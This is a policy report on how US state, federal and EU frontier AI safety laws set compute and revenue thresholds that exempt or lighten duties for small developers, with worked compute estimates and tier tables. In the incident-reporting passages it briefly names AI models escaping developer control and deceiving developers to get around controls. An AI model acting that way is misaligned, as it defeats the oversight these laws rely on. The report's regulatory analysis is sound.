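# Exempting small AI developers from safety obligations: how thresholds are set and whether jurisdictions should share them

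## What small-developer exemptions are and what they exempt from

A small-developer exemption releases a company from some or all of the duties in an AI safety law because the company, or the model it has built, falls below a stated size. These laws cover the most capable general-purpose AI models, usually called frontier models, and a short list of severe harms, such as a model helping someone build a biological weapon or carrying out a cyberattack without human supervision. California, New York and Illinois have enacted such laws, and the European Union has similar rules in one chapter of its AI Act. In the three states, who must comply depends first on the amount of computation used to train a model and then on the developer's annual revenue, while in the EU it depends mainly on computation.

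### The duties

CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* compares nine state bills, international codes and industry proposals, and finds four measures in all of them: a safety framework, publication of that framework, risk assessment and risk mitigation. Most of the nine also include incident reporting and whistleblower protections.

AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an archived copy of the California statute, sets out these duties in what is now their usual American form. A safety framework is a document describing how a developer looks for catastrophic risks in its models and what it does about them. The developer must publish it, review it every year and follow it. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable risk that a model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. A risk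 assessment examines whether a particular model could contribute to such harm, including while the company's own staff use it before release.

Developers publish a transparency report with each new model. The short form gives the release date, languages, intended uses and a way to contact the developer. The long form adds summaries of the risk assessments and of how much outside evaluators took part. Developers file an incident report to notify a government office that something has gone wrong, for instance that a model has escaped its developer's control and injured someone. They have 15 days to file one in California, and 72 hours under the New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. All three states shorten the deadline to 24 hours when an incident puts someone in imminent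 danger.

In an independent audit, an outside firm with no financial interest in the developer checks whether the developer has complied. Legislators disagree about this duty more than about the others. Of the three states, only Illinois requires audits, which must take place every year from January 2028, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's summary, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). California's legislators dropped an audit requirement from their bill to address opponents' concerns, according to a California State Assembly analysis. A whistleblower channel lets employees who work on these risks report a danger anonymously inside the company, and the company may not retaliate against them. New York's legislators removed whistleblower protections that were in an early draft.

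### Three meanings of "exemption"

People use the word for three quite different arrangements, and much confusion in the debate comes from running them together.

A developer can be out of scope, meaning that the law does not apply to it at all. In California, a company is out of scope if all its models took 10^26 operations or fewer to train, so it has no duty under the statute to publish anything or notify anyone. Developers are usually left out because of their size, but New York also leaves out its accredited universities to the extent that they are doing academic research, however much computation they use.

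A developer can also be in scope but have reduced duties. The three states call anyone above 10^26 operations a "frontier developer" and keep the heavier duties for a "large frontier developer", which together with its affiliates also had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. A frontier developer below the revenue threshold still has to publish the short transparency report, report critical incidents and refrain from misleading the public about catastrophic risk, but it does not have to write a safety framework. In all three states, only large frontier developers face civil penalties for breaking these rules, though in California an employee of a smaller one who suffers retaliation can still sue. CSIS describes SB 53 as covering only developers with at least $500 million in revenue, but the statute places several duties on every frontier developer.

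The remaining arrangement is lighter compliance, in which small developers have the same duties but face lower fines or simpler paperwork. The EU uses it most. Under the AI Act's general penalty rules, the maximum fine is a fixed sum or a percentage of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher for big companies and whichever is lower for small and medium-sized ones. Eligibility depends on the EU's ordinary size classes for firms, which are based on staff and turnover or assets, not on a firm's AI work. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July 2026, cites the standard definitions of small and medium-sized enterprises and of "small mid-caps".

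The step from reduced duties to out of scope probably matters most for safety. A company with reduced duties must still report when its model causes serious harm, but if the company is out of scope, the authorities may not know the model exists.

### Training compute

Since the amount of computation decides who is in scope in all these places, it helps to know how anyone arrives at the figure. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations that a developer's machines perform while training a model. The unit is the FLOP, a floating-point operation, which is one addition or multiplication of two numbers. A language model consists of parameters, which are adjustable numbers, and it learns by processing tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For most models of this type a simple approximation holds:

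C ≈ 6 × N × D

where C is training compute, N the number of parameters and D the number of tokens in the training run.

The 6 is the number of operations that training performs per parameter for each token, as *CWM* (2025), a paper on a language model for computer code, explains. In the forward pass, when the model makes its prediction, each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition, which makes 2 operations. In the backward pass, the training program works out how to correct the model. This takes another 4 operations, 2 for the calculation with respect to each layer's inputs and 2 for the calculation with respect to the parameters.

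Training a model with 300 billion parameters on 20 trillion tokens takes about 6 × (3 × 10^11) × (2 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25 operations. This is more than three times the EU's threshold for its strictest duties (10^25) and a little over a third of the American states' threshold (10^26). With the same number of parameters, the developer would need about 56 trillion tokens to reach the American threshold.

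A second method estimates training compute from the hardware, by multiplying the number of chips by the seconds they ran, their peak speed and the share of that speed they achieved. For example, 20,000 chips with a peak of 10^15 operations per second, running at 40% of peak, would take about 52 days to perform the example model's 3.6 × 10^25 operations. The European Commission (2025), in its *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models*, accepts either method and asks for an estimate accurate to within 30%. The example model's true figure would then be between 2.5 and 4.7 × 10^25, still between the two thresholds. With the same margin, a model estimated at 9 × 10^24 could have used as much as 1.2 × 10^25, which is above the lower threshold.

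The formula is a rule of thumb for dense models, which use every parameter for every token. Many recent models are sparse and use only a fraction of their parameters for each token, so N has to be the number of active parameters. A sparse model with a trillion parameters, of which 40 billion are active, would need only 4.8 × 10^24 operations to train on the same 20 trillion tokens. That is below both thresholds, even though the model is more than three times the size of the dense one.

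Later stages of training complicate the count further. In reinforcement learning, a model generates answers and then learns from their scores, so both steps require computation. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) counts roughly 10 operations per parameter per token for this process, instead of 6. Regulators also differ on what belongs in the total. The American state definitions include the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification. The European Commission also wants developers to include the computation used to generate privately held synthetic data (text that another model wrote for training purposes), even for data they discarded. If a developer generates 100 samples and keeps 10, all 100 count. The same model could therefore have a higher total under the Commission's approach than under the state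 definitions.

### Why small developers get an exemption

After vetoing an earlier, stricter bill in September 2024, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, asked a group of academics for advice on regulating frontier AI. The scoping chapter of the resulting paper, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), starts from the principle of proportionality, which holds that government's demands on an organisation should match the risk it poses and not exceed what it has the resources to do. The standard tool for this is a threshold, which the report defines as a simple decision rule in which a regulator compares some quantity with a fixed value and gives more scrutiny to whoever exceeds it.

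Legislators have several reasons to exempt small developers. Compliance weighs more heavily on small companies in proportion to their revenue because much of its cost is fixed. Writing a safety framework or preparing for an audit takes a certain amount of work whether a company earns $10 million a year or $10 billion. A newcomer that has to pay for compliance before it has any customers may also never start, and the law then protects the established companies it was written to restrain. American law has long had similar exemptions. Bommasani and colleagues cite the Fair Labor Standards Act, under which businesses with less than $500,000 in annual revenue fall below the enterprise coverage threshold and avoid its record-keeping duties.

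Regulators also have limited capacity. Someone competent has to read every framework and incident report, and an office with few technical staff will do better work on five developers than on five hundred. The Federal Reserve applies the same logic to bank supervision, giving heightened scrutiny to American banks with $250 billion or more in assets.

The last of the four reasons, and the most contestable, is a presumption that small developers are less dangerous. In the findings at the start of SB 53, California's legislators wrote that they wanted to avoid "burdening smaller companies behind the frontier", but they also conceded that models from smaller companies may pose significant catastrophic risk in future, and that the state may then need another law.

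Cost and entry concern companies, whereas danger concerns models. Rich companies and very capable models have often gone together because only rich companies could afford the training. But a start-up with large investments and hardly any revenue can train a frontier model, and a supermarket chain with enormous revenue may train no significant models. The American states therefore apply two tests in sequence, first to the computation used for the model and then to the company's revenue. This leaves the well-funded start-up with reduced duties, a compromise that is sensible for sparing young companies but doubtful for preventing catastrophes.

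Bommasani and colleagues accept that any threshold will be imperfect. Most risks rise gradually, but a threshold is a sharp cutoff, and legislators have to choose something measurable even when the danger itself is not. They sort the possible measures into four groups: properties of the developer, such as headcount or revenue; resources used in development, such as training compute; properties of the model, such as its score on a test of hacking skill; and impact, such as the number of users. They advise starting with the law's purpose and picking the measure closest to it. A law meant to protect start-ups can reasonably use revenue or headcount, while a law against misuse would do better with test results.

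Practical considerations narrow the choice of measure. A developer can estimate compute before training starts, but it learns its model's test results only once the model exists, and the number of users later still. Both are too late for any duty that concerns how to train the model. It also matters whether people agree on how to measure the quantity and whether outsiders can check it. Without outside checks, many developers may decide that they are not covered. California's SB 53 requires a state department to recommend each year whether to update the law's definitions, taking into account how early a developer can know whether it is covered, how simple that is to determine and whether others can verify it.

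### Why a shared threshold

A developer that puts a model online usually offers it in many jurisdictions at once, so it has to check its status under each one's law. If the thresholds differ, it may count as large in one jurisdiction and small in another, and need separate calculations and legal advice for each. Bommasani and colleagues encourage states to try new policies, but call harmonisation across jurisdictions "critical to reducing compliance burdens on developers". Concern about a patchwork of state laws is also the main argument in Washington for a single federal rule. California's annual review must align the state's definitions with any that federal law adopts, so far as this is consistent with the purposes of SB 53.

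The argument for sharing thresholds has limits, because jurisdictions are not all concerned about the same harms. The EU counts large-scale manipulation and violations of fundamental rights among the risks its biggest developers must manage, and the American states do not, so a threshold that suits one may be wrong for the other. CSIS also sees value in states trying different rules before Congress settles on one. And if every jurisdiction adopts the same misplaced threshold, no other jurisdiction will catch what it misses.

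Where to set the threshold and whether jurisdictions should share it are separate questions. By default, the EU applies its strictest set of duties to the developer of the 300-billion-parameter model, while the three American states' frontier laws impose no duties on that developer if it has trained nothing larger. Using the same threshold in the EU and the states would end that discrepancy, but it would not establish whether the threshold should be 10^25, 10^26 or based on something other than compute.

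## Thresholds in US state laws and federal bills

American legislators have kept the compute threshold at 10^26 operations since California's first frontier AI bill in 2024, but they have changed the accompanying financial test several times. Early bills used the cost of training a model, later ones used the developer's annual revenue, and the latest major bill in Congress combines revenue with spending on AI. Suppose a start-up earns $20 million a year and has spent $150 million of its investors' money on computing, all of it to train one model a little above 10^26 operations. Its duties would differ from bill to bill because the financial tests differ.

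### SB 1047 and the cost of training

State senator Scott Wiener's SB 1047 would have applied to models that took 10^26 operations and more than $100 million to train. According to *SB 53* (2025), the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of the bill's successor for a July 2025 hearing, before training a model, developers would have needed a safety protocol and the ability to shut the model down completely. Before release, they would have had to assess whether the model could cause critical harm, and they could not have released one that posed an unreasonable risk of it. An outside auditor would have checked their compliance.

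Both parts of this test concern the model. The bill had a single level of duty and took no account of a developer's income, so the start-up would have had the same obligations as Google.

SB 1047's compute and cost thresholds also overlap. A chip with a peak of 10^15 operations per second, running at 40% of peak, needs about 69 million hours to perform 10^26 operations. Training at that scale therefore costs $100 million when an hour of chip time costs about $1.44. At higher prices, any model that passes the compute threshold also passes the cost threshold, so only compute determines whether the bill applies. A developer paying less can pass the compute threshold and still be exempt. At $1 an hour, for example, it could have trained a model with 1.4 × 10^26 operations before SB 1047 applied. A fixed cost threshold therefore exempts larger and larger models as computing gets cheaper.

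In his September 2024 message vetoing SB 1047, Governor Newsom wrote that focusing on the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", and that smaller, specialised models might prove equally or more dangerous. Taken at face value, this is an argument against any threshold based on size. Yet California's next bill kept the compute threshold and eventually added one for company size. It differed from SB 1047 mainly in its duties, since Wiener dropped the ban on releasing unreasonably risky models and the shutdown requirement.

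### How SB 53 acquired a revenue threshold

Wiener's SB 53 relied on disclosure. The version of 8 July 2025 defined a "large developer" as anyone who had trained, or begun to train, at least one foundation model with more than 10^26 operations. A foundation model is one trained on broad data and adaptable to many tasks. The definition had no financial test, so a start-up that met the compute threshold would have had every duty in the bill.

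At the hearing on 16 July, Wiener agreed to add a second condition, annual gross revenue above $100 million. In its July analysis, the committee explained that the condition was meant to avoid overburdening smaller start-ups. It also drew on the report by Bommasani and colleagues, who thought that compute thresholds, if used at all, might work best as a first filter to identify, with little effort, developers who may deserve closer scrutiny. The committee took the $100 million figure from a proposal that the AI company Anthropic had published nine days before the hearing.

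Concern for start-ups supports a revenue threshold, but the appeal to Bommasani and colleagues is weak. They wanted a better way to identify which models need scrutiny, and a company's revenue is less informative about a model than compute is. In their report, they also caution against generic thresholds based on the developer, because small entities can build influential and potentially risky models, as the Chinese company DeepSeek had shown.

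At this stage the revenue test exempted a developer from all of the duties or from none. The start-up had every duty under the text of 8 July, but the committee's amendments would have exempted it from all of them.

Legislators rewrote the test again in amendments dated 5 September, raising the revenue threshold to $500 million. In its analysis of 11 September, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection lists the increase among changes made "to address opposition concerns", along with a cut in the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. The committee did not estimate how many developers earn between $100 million and $500 million, or what compliance would cost them. On this evidence, the $500 million threshold, which three states now use, began as a concession to the bill's opponents.

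The same amendments created the lower tier, which requires a short transparency report and incident reports. The start-up therefore faced more regulation under the September version than under the July one, even though the revenue threshold had risen fivefold. Companies earning between $100 million and $500 million benefited because they no longer had to write a safety framework. The largest developers also benefited because their duties no longer covered foundation models below the compute threshold. However, legislators broadened the definition of a catastrophe by lowering the number of deaths or serious injuries required from more than 100 to more than 50.

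The concession did not satisfy all the opponents. In a joint letter, the California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade groups, the Computer & Communications Industry Association and TechNet, argued that the bill should focus on a model's risk, not its developer's size. They cited DeepSeek and quoted the warning from Bommasani and colleagues. They described the bill as covering only developers with at least $500 million in revenue, which overlooks the new lower tier. But they were right that a smaller developer of an equally capable model would avoid the main duties.

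Anthropic supported the bill and defended the exemption by arguing that smaller companies are less likely to develop powerful models. That is true of small companies in general, but it is a poor defence of the revenue threshold, which only affects companies that have passed 10^26 operations. The compute threshold already exempts all the others.

### New York and Illinois

California Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025. New York's legislature had already passed its RAISE Act, which took the older approach of basing the threshold on spending. It applied to developers that had spent more than $100 million on computing to train frontier models. A start-up that had spent $150 million would have been subject to all of the act's duties.

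Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act on 19 December 2025 with chapter amendments, a New York practice in which the governor signs a bill on the understanding that the legislature will then pass agreed changes. Gluck compares the amended text with California's law in *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act*. Both laws now use the same two thresholds. The start-up went from full duties to reduced ones in New York because its duties now depend on its revenue, which was irrelevant before the amendments. The amendments also cut the maximum penalties by nine-tenths. A first violation can now cost a developer up to $1 million instead of $10 million, and a repeat up to $3 million instead of $30 million.

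The New York and California laws still differ in scope. New York's applies only to models that someone develops, deploys or operates at least partly in the state, which probably excludes few models available online. Its exemption for universities covers only their academic research, so a university that sold access to a frontier model would presumably have duties for that part of its work. California has no such exemption, so as its statute is worded, a private university with more than $500 million in revenue would become a large frontier developer if it trained one model above the compute threshold. Training at that scale costs around $100 million, so few universities are likely to do it soon.

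Illinois followed on 6 July 2026 with SB 315, which keeps both of California's thresholds and adds annual audits. A company that passes $500 million in revenue therefore takes on more new work at once in Illinois than in California. Nobody chose that figure with audits in mind, because California's legislators raised the revenue threshold and dropped audits in the same round of concessions.

Utah also considered these thresholds. *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (Broadband Breakfast, 2026), a policy news article, reports that Representative Doug Fiefia's HB 286, which used 10^26 operations and $500 million, passed a House committee without dissent but died in the state Senate after the White House wrote to oppose it. Fiefia plans to bring the bill back in the coming session, according to *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026).

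### Which duties apply below $500 million

The table shows how California divides its duties between the two tiers. The last two rows are additions by New York and Illinois.

| Duty or liability | Frontier developer with revenue of $500 million or less | Large frontier developer |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a short transparency report with each new or substantially modified frontier model | Yes | Yes |
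| Report critical safety incidents to the state | Yes | Yes |
| Make no materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk | Yes | Yes |
| Refrain from retaliating against safety staff who report a danger | Yes | Yes |
| Publish a safety framework, follow it and review it every year | No | Yes |
| Add summaries of risk assessments, and of outside evaluators' part in them, to the transparency report | No | Yes |
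| Send the state summaries of risks from internal use, normally every three months | No | Yes |
| Run an anonymous internal channel for staff concerns | No | Yes |
| Civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation | No | Yes |
| New York: file a disclosure statement on ownership and pay a share of the regulator's costs | No | Yes |
| Illinois: undergo an annual independent audit, from January 2028 | No | Yes |

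Gluck lists the risk summaries and the anonymous channel as duties of every frontier developer in California, but the statute imposes both only on large frontier developers, also according to the committee's September analysis. New York has no whistleblower provisions, so its smaller frontier developers have only the first three duties in the table.

Incident reporting is the most important duty in the lower tier, but the September amendments narrowed it mostly to incidents that cause actual harm. If someone steals a start-up's model weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), the start-up has to tell California only if the theft results in death or bodily injury. The only incidents developers must report even when no one is injured are those in which a model deceives its developer to get around controls, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. New York defines incidents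 the same way. California encourages but does not require developers to report incidents with models trained using fewer than 10^26 operations.

A developer enters the lower tier when it begins training a model that it intends to take past 10^26 operations, even if it has released nothing. Entry to the upper tier is slower because it depends on revenue in the previous calendar year. A company that earns $100 million in 2026 and $2 billion in 2027 keeps its reduced duties until January 2028. Affiliates' revenue counts, so a large company cannot avoid the upper tier by training its models in a small subsidiary.

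New York's disclosure statements may be useful outside the state. The regulator, the Department of Financial Services, will publish a list of the large frontier developers that have filed one, so outsiders can see which companies consider themselves large and ask about any that are missing.

### Thresholds in the federal bills

Congress took up the subject later, starting from California's figures. On 4 June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a discussion draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. According to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026), the draft's main duties would apply to developers that build the most powerful models and have more than $500 million in annual revenue. They would have to publish a safety framework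 and hire licensed independent auditors to check their compliance every six months. Penalties could reach $1 million per violation per day. The draft would also have frozen state laws on AI development for three years, after which both the freeze and the auditing rules would expire unless Congress renewed them.

Seven weeks later, the same sponsors introduced the frontier AI part as a separate bill. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) keeps 10^26 operations as the entry threshold but divides developers into three tiers by their revenue and AI spending over the preceding 36 months. A developer has to pass both financial thresholds to enter a higher tier.

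| Tier | Financial test over 36 months | Duties that begin at this tier |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | None | Transparency report with each new model; incident reports within 72 hours, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger |
| Large frontier developer | Revenue above $50 million and AI development spending of at least $1 billion | Safety framework; annual compliance audit; regular summaries of risks from internal use; registration and fees |
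| Very large frontier developer | Revenue above $5 billion and AI development spending of at least $10 billion | Continuing assessment by a federally licensed verifier, with a report at least every six months |

The annual auditor checks whether the developer has followed its own framework. The licensed verifier also judges whether the framework is good enough, by asking whether the developer has reduced catastrophic risk to the point where a model's expected benefits outweigh it. Under the June draft, a company earning $800 million a year would have needed a licensed auditor every six months. Under the FRONTIER Act, the same company stays below the top tier because its revenue over three years totals $2.4 billion. It would need an ordinary audit once a year if it had spent $1 billion on AI.

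The bill's "large" tier has the same name as the states' but covers a different group of companies. The bill's revenue threshold of $50 million over three years averages less than $17 million a year, about a thirtieth of the state threshold, so for most companies classification would depend on the spending test. If our start-up has earned $20 million in each of the last three years, it passes the revenue test but remains in the lowest tier because it has spent only $150 million. A rival with the same revenue and $1.5 billion in AI spending would be a large frontier developer under the federal bill but have reduced duties in all three states. A manufacturer with $10 billion in annual revenue that had spent $400 million on AI and trained one model above 10^26 operations would be large under the state laws but not under the bill.

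The spending test fixes much of what is odd about using revenue alone, since it measures how seriously a company is developing AI. But a laboratory that has sold nothing falls below the revenue threshold and stays in the lowest tier however much it spends. That may be a deliberate allowance for young companies, but a company spending $1 billion hardly fits the usual picture of a start-up that cannot afford a compliance team.

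The bill's spending test counts money spent on developing, training, fine-tuning, modifying, securing and evaluating AI, whether the company books it as a current expense or as an investment. It does not list the cost of running finished models for customers. A company that uses the same data centre for both training and serving customers would presumably have to divide the cost, and how it does so could determine its tier if it is near a threshold. Revenue is easier to establish. Both tests are recalculated on the first day of each month, so a fast-growing company would move to a higher tier sooner than under the states' calendar-year rule.

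The bill is stricter on the smallest frontier developers than the state laws are. Its penalty of up to $1 million per violation, with each day counting as a new violation, applies to every frontier developer, not just large ones. It also counts any unauthorised access to a model's weights and any loss of control as a critical incident, even if no one is hurt. The start-up would have to report the theft of its model to the federal government within 72 hours and could be fined if it didn't.

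Another bill in Congress, the AI Kill Switch Act, would let the Department of Homeland Security order a slowdown or shutdown of powerful AI systems. Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced it on 23 July. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports that the bill covers a system only if training it cost more than $100 million in computing at US cloud prices and the operator earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. This combines SB 1047's training-cost test with California's revenue figure, but counts only revenue from the AI system, so the manufacturer with $10 billion in sales would not qualify because of its other products. The bill applies only to systems offered to others, so it would not cover a developer that keeps a model for internal use.

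Representative Pramila Jayapal, a Washington Democrat, has proposed requiring every AI company, whatever its size, to obtain a federal charter. She released the framework for her National AI Charter Act on 1 October but has not introduced it as a bill. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026), companies worth $1 billion or more would need approval from Congress, and smaller ones would need approval from a new authority. A threshold based on market value would cover well-funded laboratories without revenue, which the FRONTIER Act leaves in its lowest tier. However, the framework does not define "AI company", so it is unclear which small companies would need a charter.

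### Where the federal proposals stood in December 2026

None of these proposals had become law by early December. The FRONTIER Act went to the House Energy and Commerce Committee, among others, on the day it was introduced, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that eleven other or related AI bills had cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September.

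On 19 November Trahan released a section-by-section summary of a revised FRONTIER Act. The main announced change is that stricter state laws would remain in force. Ten days later, Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) noted that the full text had not been released. Until it is, the July figures are the latest in an actual bill.

Republicans have a reason to hurry, because Democrats will control both chambers from January. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that the midterm elections gave Democrats majorities of at least 259 seats to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate. The Russian newspaper Vedomosti's *Республиканцы в США пытаются закрепить слабое регулирование ИИ* (2026) reported that House Republicans hoped to pass their summer AI bill before the new Congress begins on 3 January 2027.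 Any bill that has not passed by then lapses, and its sponsors have to introduce it again. The bill Vedomosti describes would give a federal AI standards centre $100 million a year for three years, which matches the funding in the June draft.

The Senate has its own draft, which John Thune, the Republican majority leader, negotiated with Ted Cruz, the Republican chairman of the Commerce Committee, and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar. *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported on 10 September that senators might introduce it the following week, but days later they were still debating its contents, and it appears to have remained a draft in December. *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (Reuters, 2026) reported that the commerce secretary could demand proof that developers were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm, and could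 send government auditors to test their products. The negotiators were also discussing a power to block unsafe models, subject to challenge in federal court. Press accounts mention no size threshold. This matters more than it would in a disclosure bill, because a general duty to take reasonable steps could apply to developers of any size unless the senators add an exemption.

President Trump could also stop any of these bills. In September he said that existing powers were adequate, which Reuters took as an indication that he would not sign new AI rules. In *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), the law firm Crowell & Moring expects the Democratic majorities to press for frontier safety legislation but considers its scope and timing uncertain under divided government.

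The administration's White House Accord of September 2026 has no size threshold because its commitments are voluntary and apply only to the companies that signed it. A developer that has not signed has no commitments under it, however large its models or revenue.

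## Thresholds in the European Union and other countries

The European Union bases a developer's safety obligations on the model and does not reduce them for developers with low revenue or spending. The start-up with $20 million in annual revenue, which has reduced duties in the three American states, would have the same safety obligations as Google if it put its model on the European market. Most of the EU's concessions to small companies are in a different part of the AI Act, which covers products built with AI.

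### Two compute thresholds

The Act treats a model as a component. A model becomes part of an AI system, such as a chatbot or a program that ranks job applicants, once someone adds an interface or other parts. The company that develops a general-purpose model and puts it on the EU market is the model's provider, wherever the company is based (see the scope article in *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI*, a marked-up copy of the Act by the law firm Osborne Clarke, 2026).

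The Act sets no numerical threshold for when a model is general-purpose, so the Commission set one in its July 2025 guidelines. A model normally counts if it took more than 10^23 operations to train and can generate language, or images or video from text. A smaller, more efficient variant also counts if the larger model it is based on does, according to the legal blog Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025). Every provider of such a model must keep technical documentation, inform companies that build on the model, follow a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data.

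This lower threshold is a thousandth of the American one. A chip that performs 4 × 10^14 operations a second would take about 69,000 hours to perform 10^23 operations, which would cost about $140,000 at $2 an hour. The threshold therefore exempts hobbyists and many university groups, but few companies that train a language model from scratch. Providers that release a model and its weights under a free and open-source licence are exempt from the first two duties whatever their size, unless the model poses systemic risk.

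The safety obligations begin at 10^25 operations. Under *Article 51*, in the European Commission's online edition of the Act, a model above that threshold is presumed to have "high impact capabilities", which makes it a model with systemic risk. Recital 110, which the law firm Hannes Snellman reproduces in *Chapter V*, gives major accidents and disruption of critical sectors as examples of such risks. The provider must evaluate the model, including by attacking it to find weaknesses, and must assess and reduce the systemic risks. It must also report serious incidents and protect the model against theft.

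The Commission explained its choice of 10^25 in *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), a set of questions and answers. It wanted to capture the most advanced models, which only a handful of companies were developing, and it estimated that training one cost tens of millions of euros. Few small companies could afford to train a model above the threshold, so the high cost had some of the same effect as an exemption based on company size.

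That protection weakens as computing gets cheaper. On the same chips, 10^25 operations take about 7 million chip-hours, or $14 million at $2 an hour. A start-up can raise that much in one funding round, and it would be subject to every safety obligation in the Act once it trained and released the model. The Commission can change the threshold, but it was still 10^25 in the text of July 2026.

### Exceptions in both directions

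Passing 10^25 operations creates a presumption that a provider can contest. *Article 52*, also in the Commission's edition, requires a provider to notify the Commission within two weeks of passing the threshold or learning that it will. The notice can therefore be due before training ends. With the notice, the provider may argue that its model exceptionally poses no systemic risk. The argument must be based on the model's capabilities, as Technology's Legal Edge explains, so the provider can't rely on being a small company. If the Commission rejects the argument, the model keeps its classification.

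The Commission can also designate a model below 10^25, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists. It applies the criteria in Annex XIII of the Act, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces in *Criteria for the Designation of General-Purpose AI models with Systemic Risk*. These cover the number of parameters, the size and quality of the training data, the computation used, the kinds of input and output, test results, autonomy and access to tools, and reach. For reach, the Commission presumes a high impact on the European market once a model is available to at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU. The Commission adds in its FAQ that autonomy or tool use can be decisive for the models behind AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own.

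These criteria do not include the provider's revenue or headcount. The Commission can therefore designate a dangerous model that a small developer trained with little computation, which is the case critics of the American thresholds raise most often. California has no such power. In Europe, however, someone has to notice the model first. A provider whose model falls below the threshold for the presumption will rarely notify the Commission, though its published summary of training data at least reveals that the model exists.

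A provider can ask the Commission to reconsider a designation after six months, if it has new reasons. The Commission must also publish a list of models with systemic risk and keep it up to date. New York's planned list names companies, so someone comparing the two lists would need to know who built each model.

The Act exempts some models regardless of size. It does not apply to models developed and used solely for scientific research, or to research and testing before a model reaches the market. A laboratory that trains a very large model and keeps it for internal use may therefore have no duties in the EU, whereas in California it would have duties from the start of training.

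### Relief for SMEs and small mid-caps

The EU has two standard classes of smaller company. A small or medium-sized enterprise (SME) has fewer than 250 staff and either an annual turnover of at most €50 million or a balance sheet of at most €43 million. A small mid-cap has outgrown those limits but has fewer than 750 staff and either a turnover of at most €150 million or a balance sheet of at most €129 million. A paper from the Council of the European Union explains that these limits are three times those for SMEs.

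A company needs to meet only one of the two financial limits, so one with low sales meets the financial test however much it has raised from investors. A laboratory with 200 staff, €20 million in turnover and €2 billion in cash is an SME, as long as no larger company controls it. The size classes therefore do not reliably show which AI developers are short of money.

Most of the relief for these companies concerns high-risk AI systems, which are those used for sensitive purposes such as recruitment and law enforcement, or that perform a safety function in products such as medical devices. Their providers need extensive documentation, a quality management system and a conformity assessment, which is a check that the AI system meets the Act's requirements. Under *Article 62* in the Commission's edition, SMEs pay lower fees for that assessment and get priority in national regulatory sandboxes,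 where companies test new systems under an authority's supervision before release.

Until 2026, a company lost all its SME privileges when it grew too large to qualify as one. The Digital Omnibus on AI, the European Union's amending regulation of 8 July 2026, extended some of these privileges to small mid-caps, on the ground that they face similar administrative burdens. At the proposal stage, the European Commission estimated that the change would help another 8,250 companies.

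| Relief | SMEs | Small mid-caps |
|---|---|---|
| Simplified form for technical documentation | Yes | Yes |
| Quality management in proportion to the company's size | Yes | Yes |
| Simplified version of certain parts of quality management | Yes, if they have no partner or linked companies | No |
| Priority in national sandboxes | Yes, if they have an office or branch in the EU | No |
| Priority in an EU-level sandbox, if the Commission sets one up | Yes | Yes |
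| Lower fees for conformity assessment | Yes | No |
| Lower maximum fine for most breaches | Yes | Yes |
| Lower maximum fine for prohibited practices | Yes | No |

The Omnibus also helped SMEs themselves. Previously only microenterprises, which have fewer than 10 staff, could use the simplified version of quality management.

The difference in fines can be large. For most breaches, the maximum is based on two figures, €15 million and 3% of worldwide turnover. Small mid-caps now face the lower of the two, as SMEs already did, so one with €120 million in turnover risks at most €3.6 million. For prohibited practices, small mid-caps still face the general maximum, which is the higher of €35 million and 7% of turnover. The same company could therefore be fined €35 million, more than a quarter of its turnover. If it were an SME, the maximum would be 7%, or €8.4 million.

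The regulation took effect on 27 July 2026, but much of the relief has no practical use yet. The simplified form will not be needed until the duties for high-risk systems start, on 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Member states have until August 2027 to open their sandboxes. The lower maximum fine is already relevant because it also covers transparency rules that have applied since August 2026, such as the duty to tell people that they are talking to a machine.

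### How little of this reaches model providers

A small company that builds a general-purpose model gets almost none of this relief for the model itself. *Article 101*, again in the Commission's edition, caps its fines at 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It sets no lower cap for SMEs, and the Omnibus did not add one.

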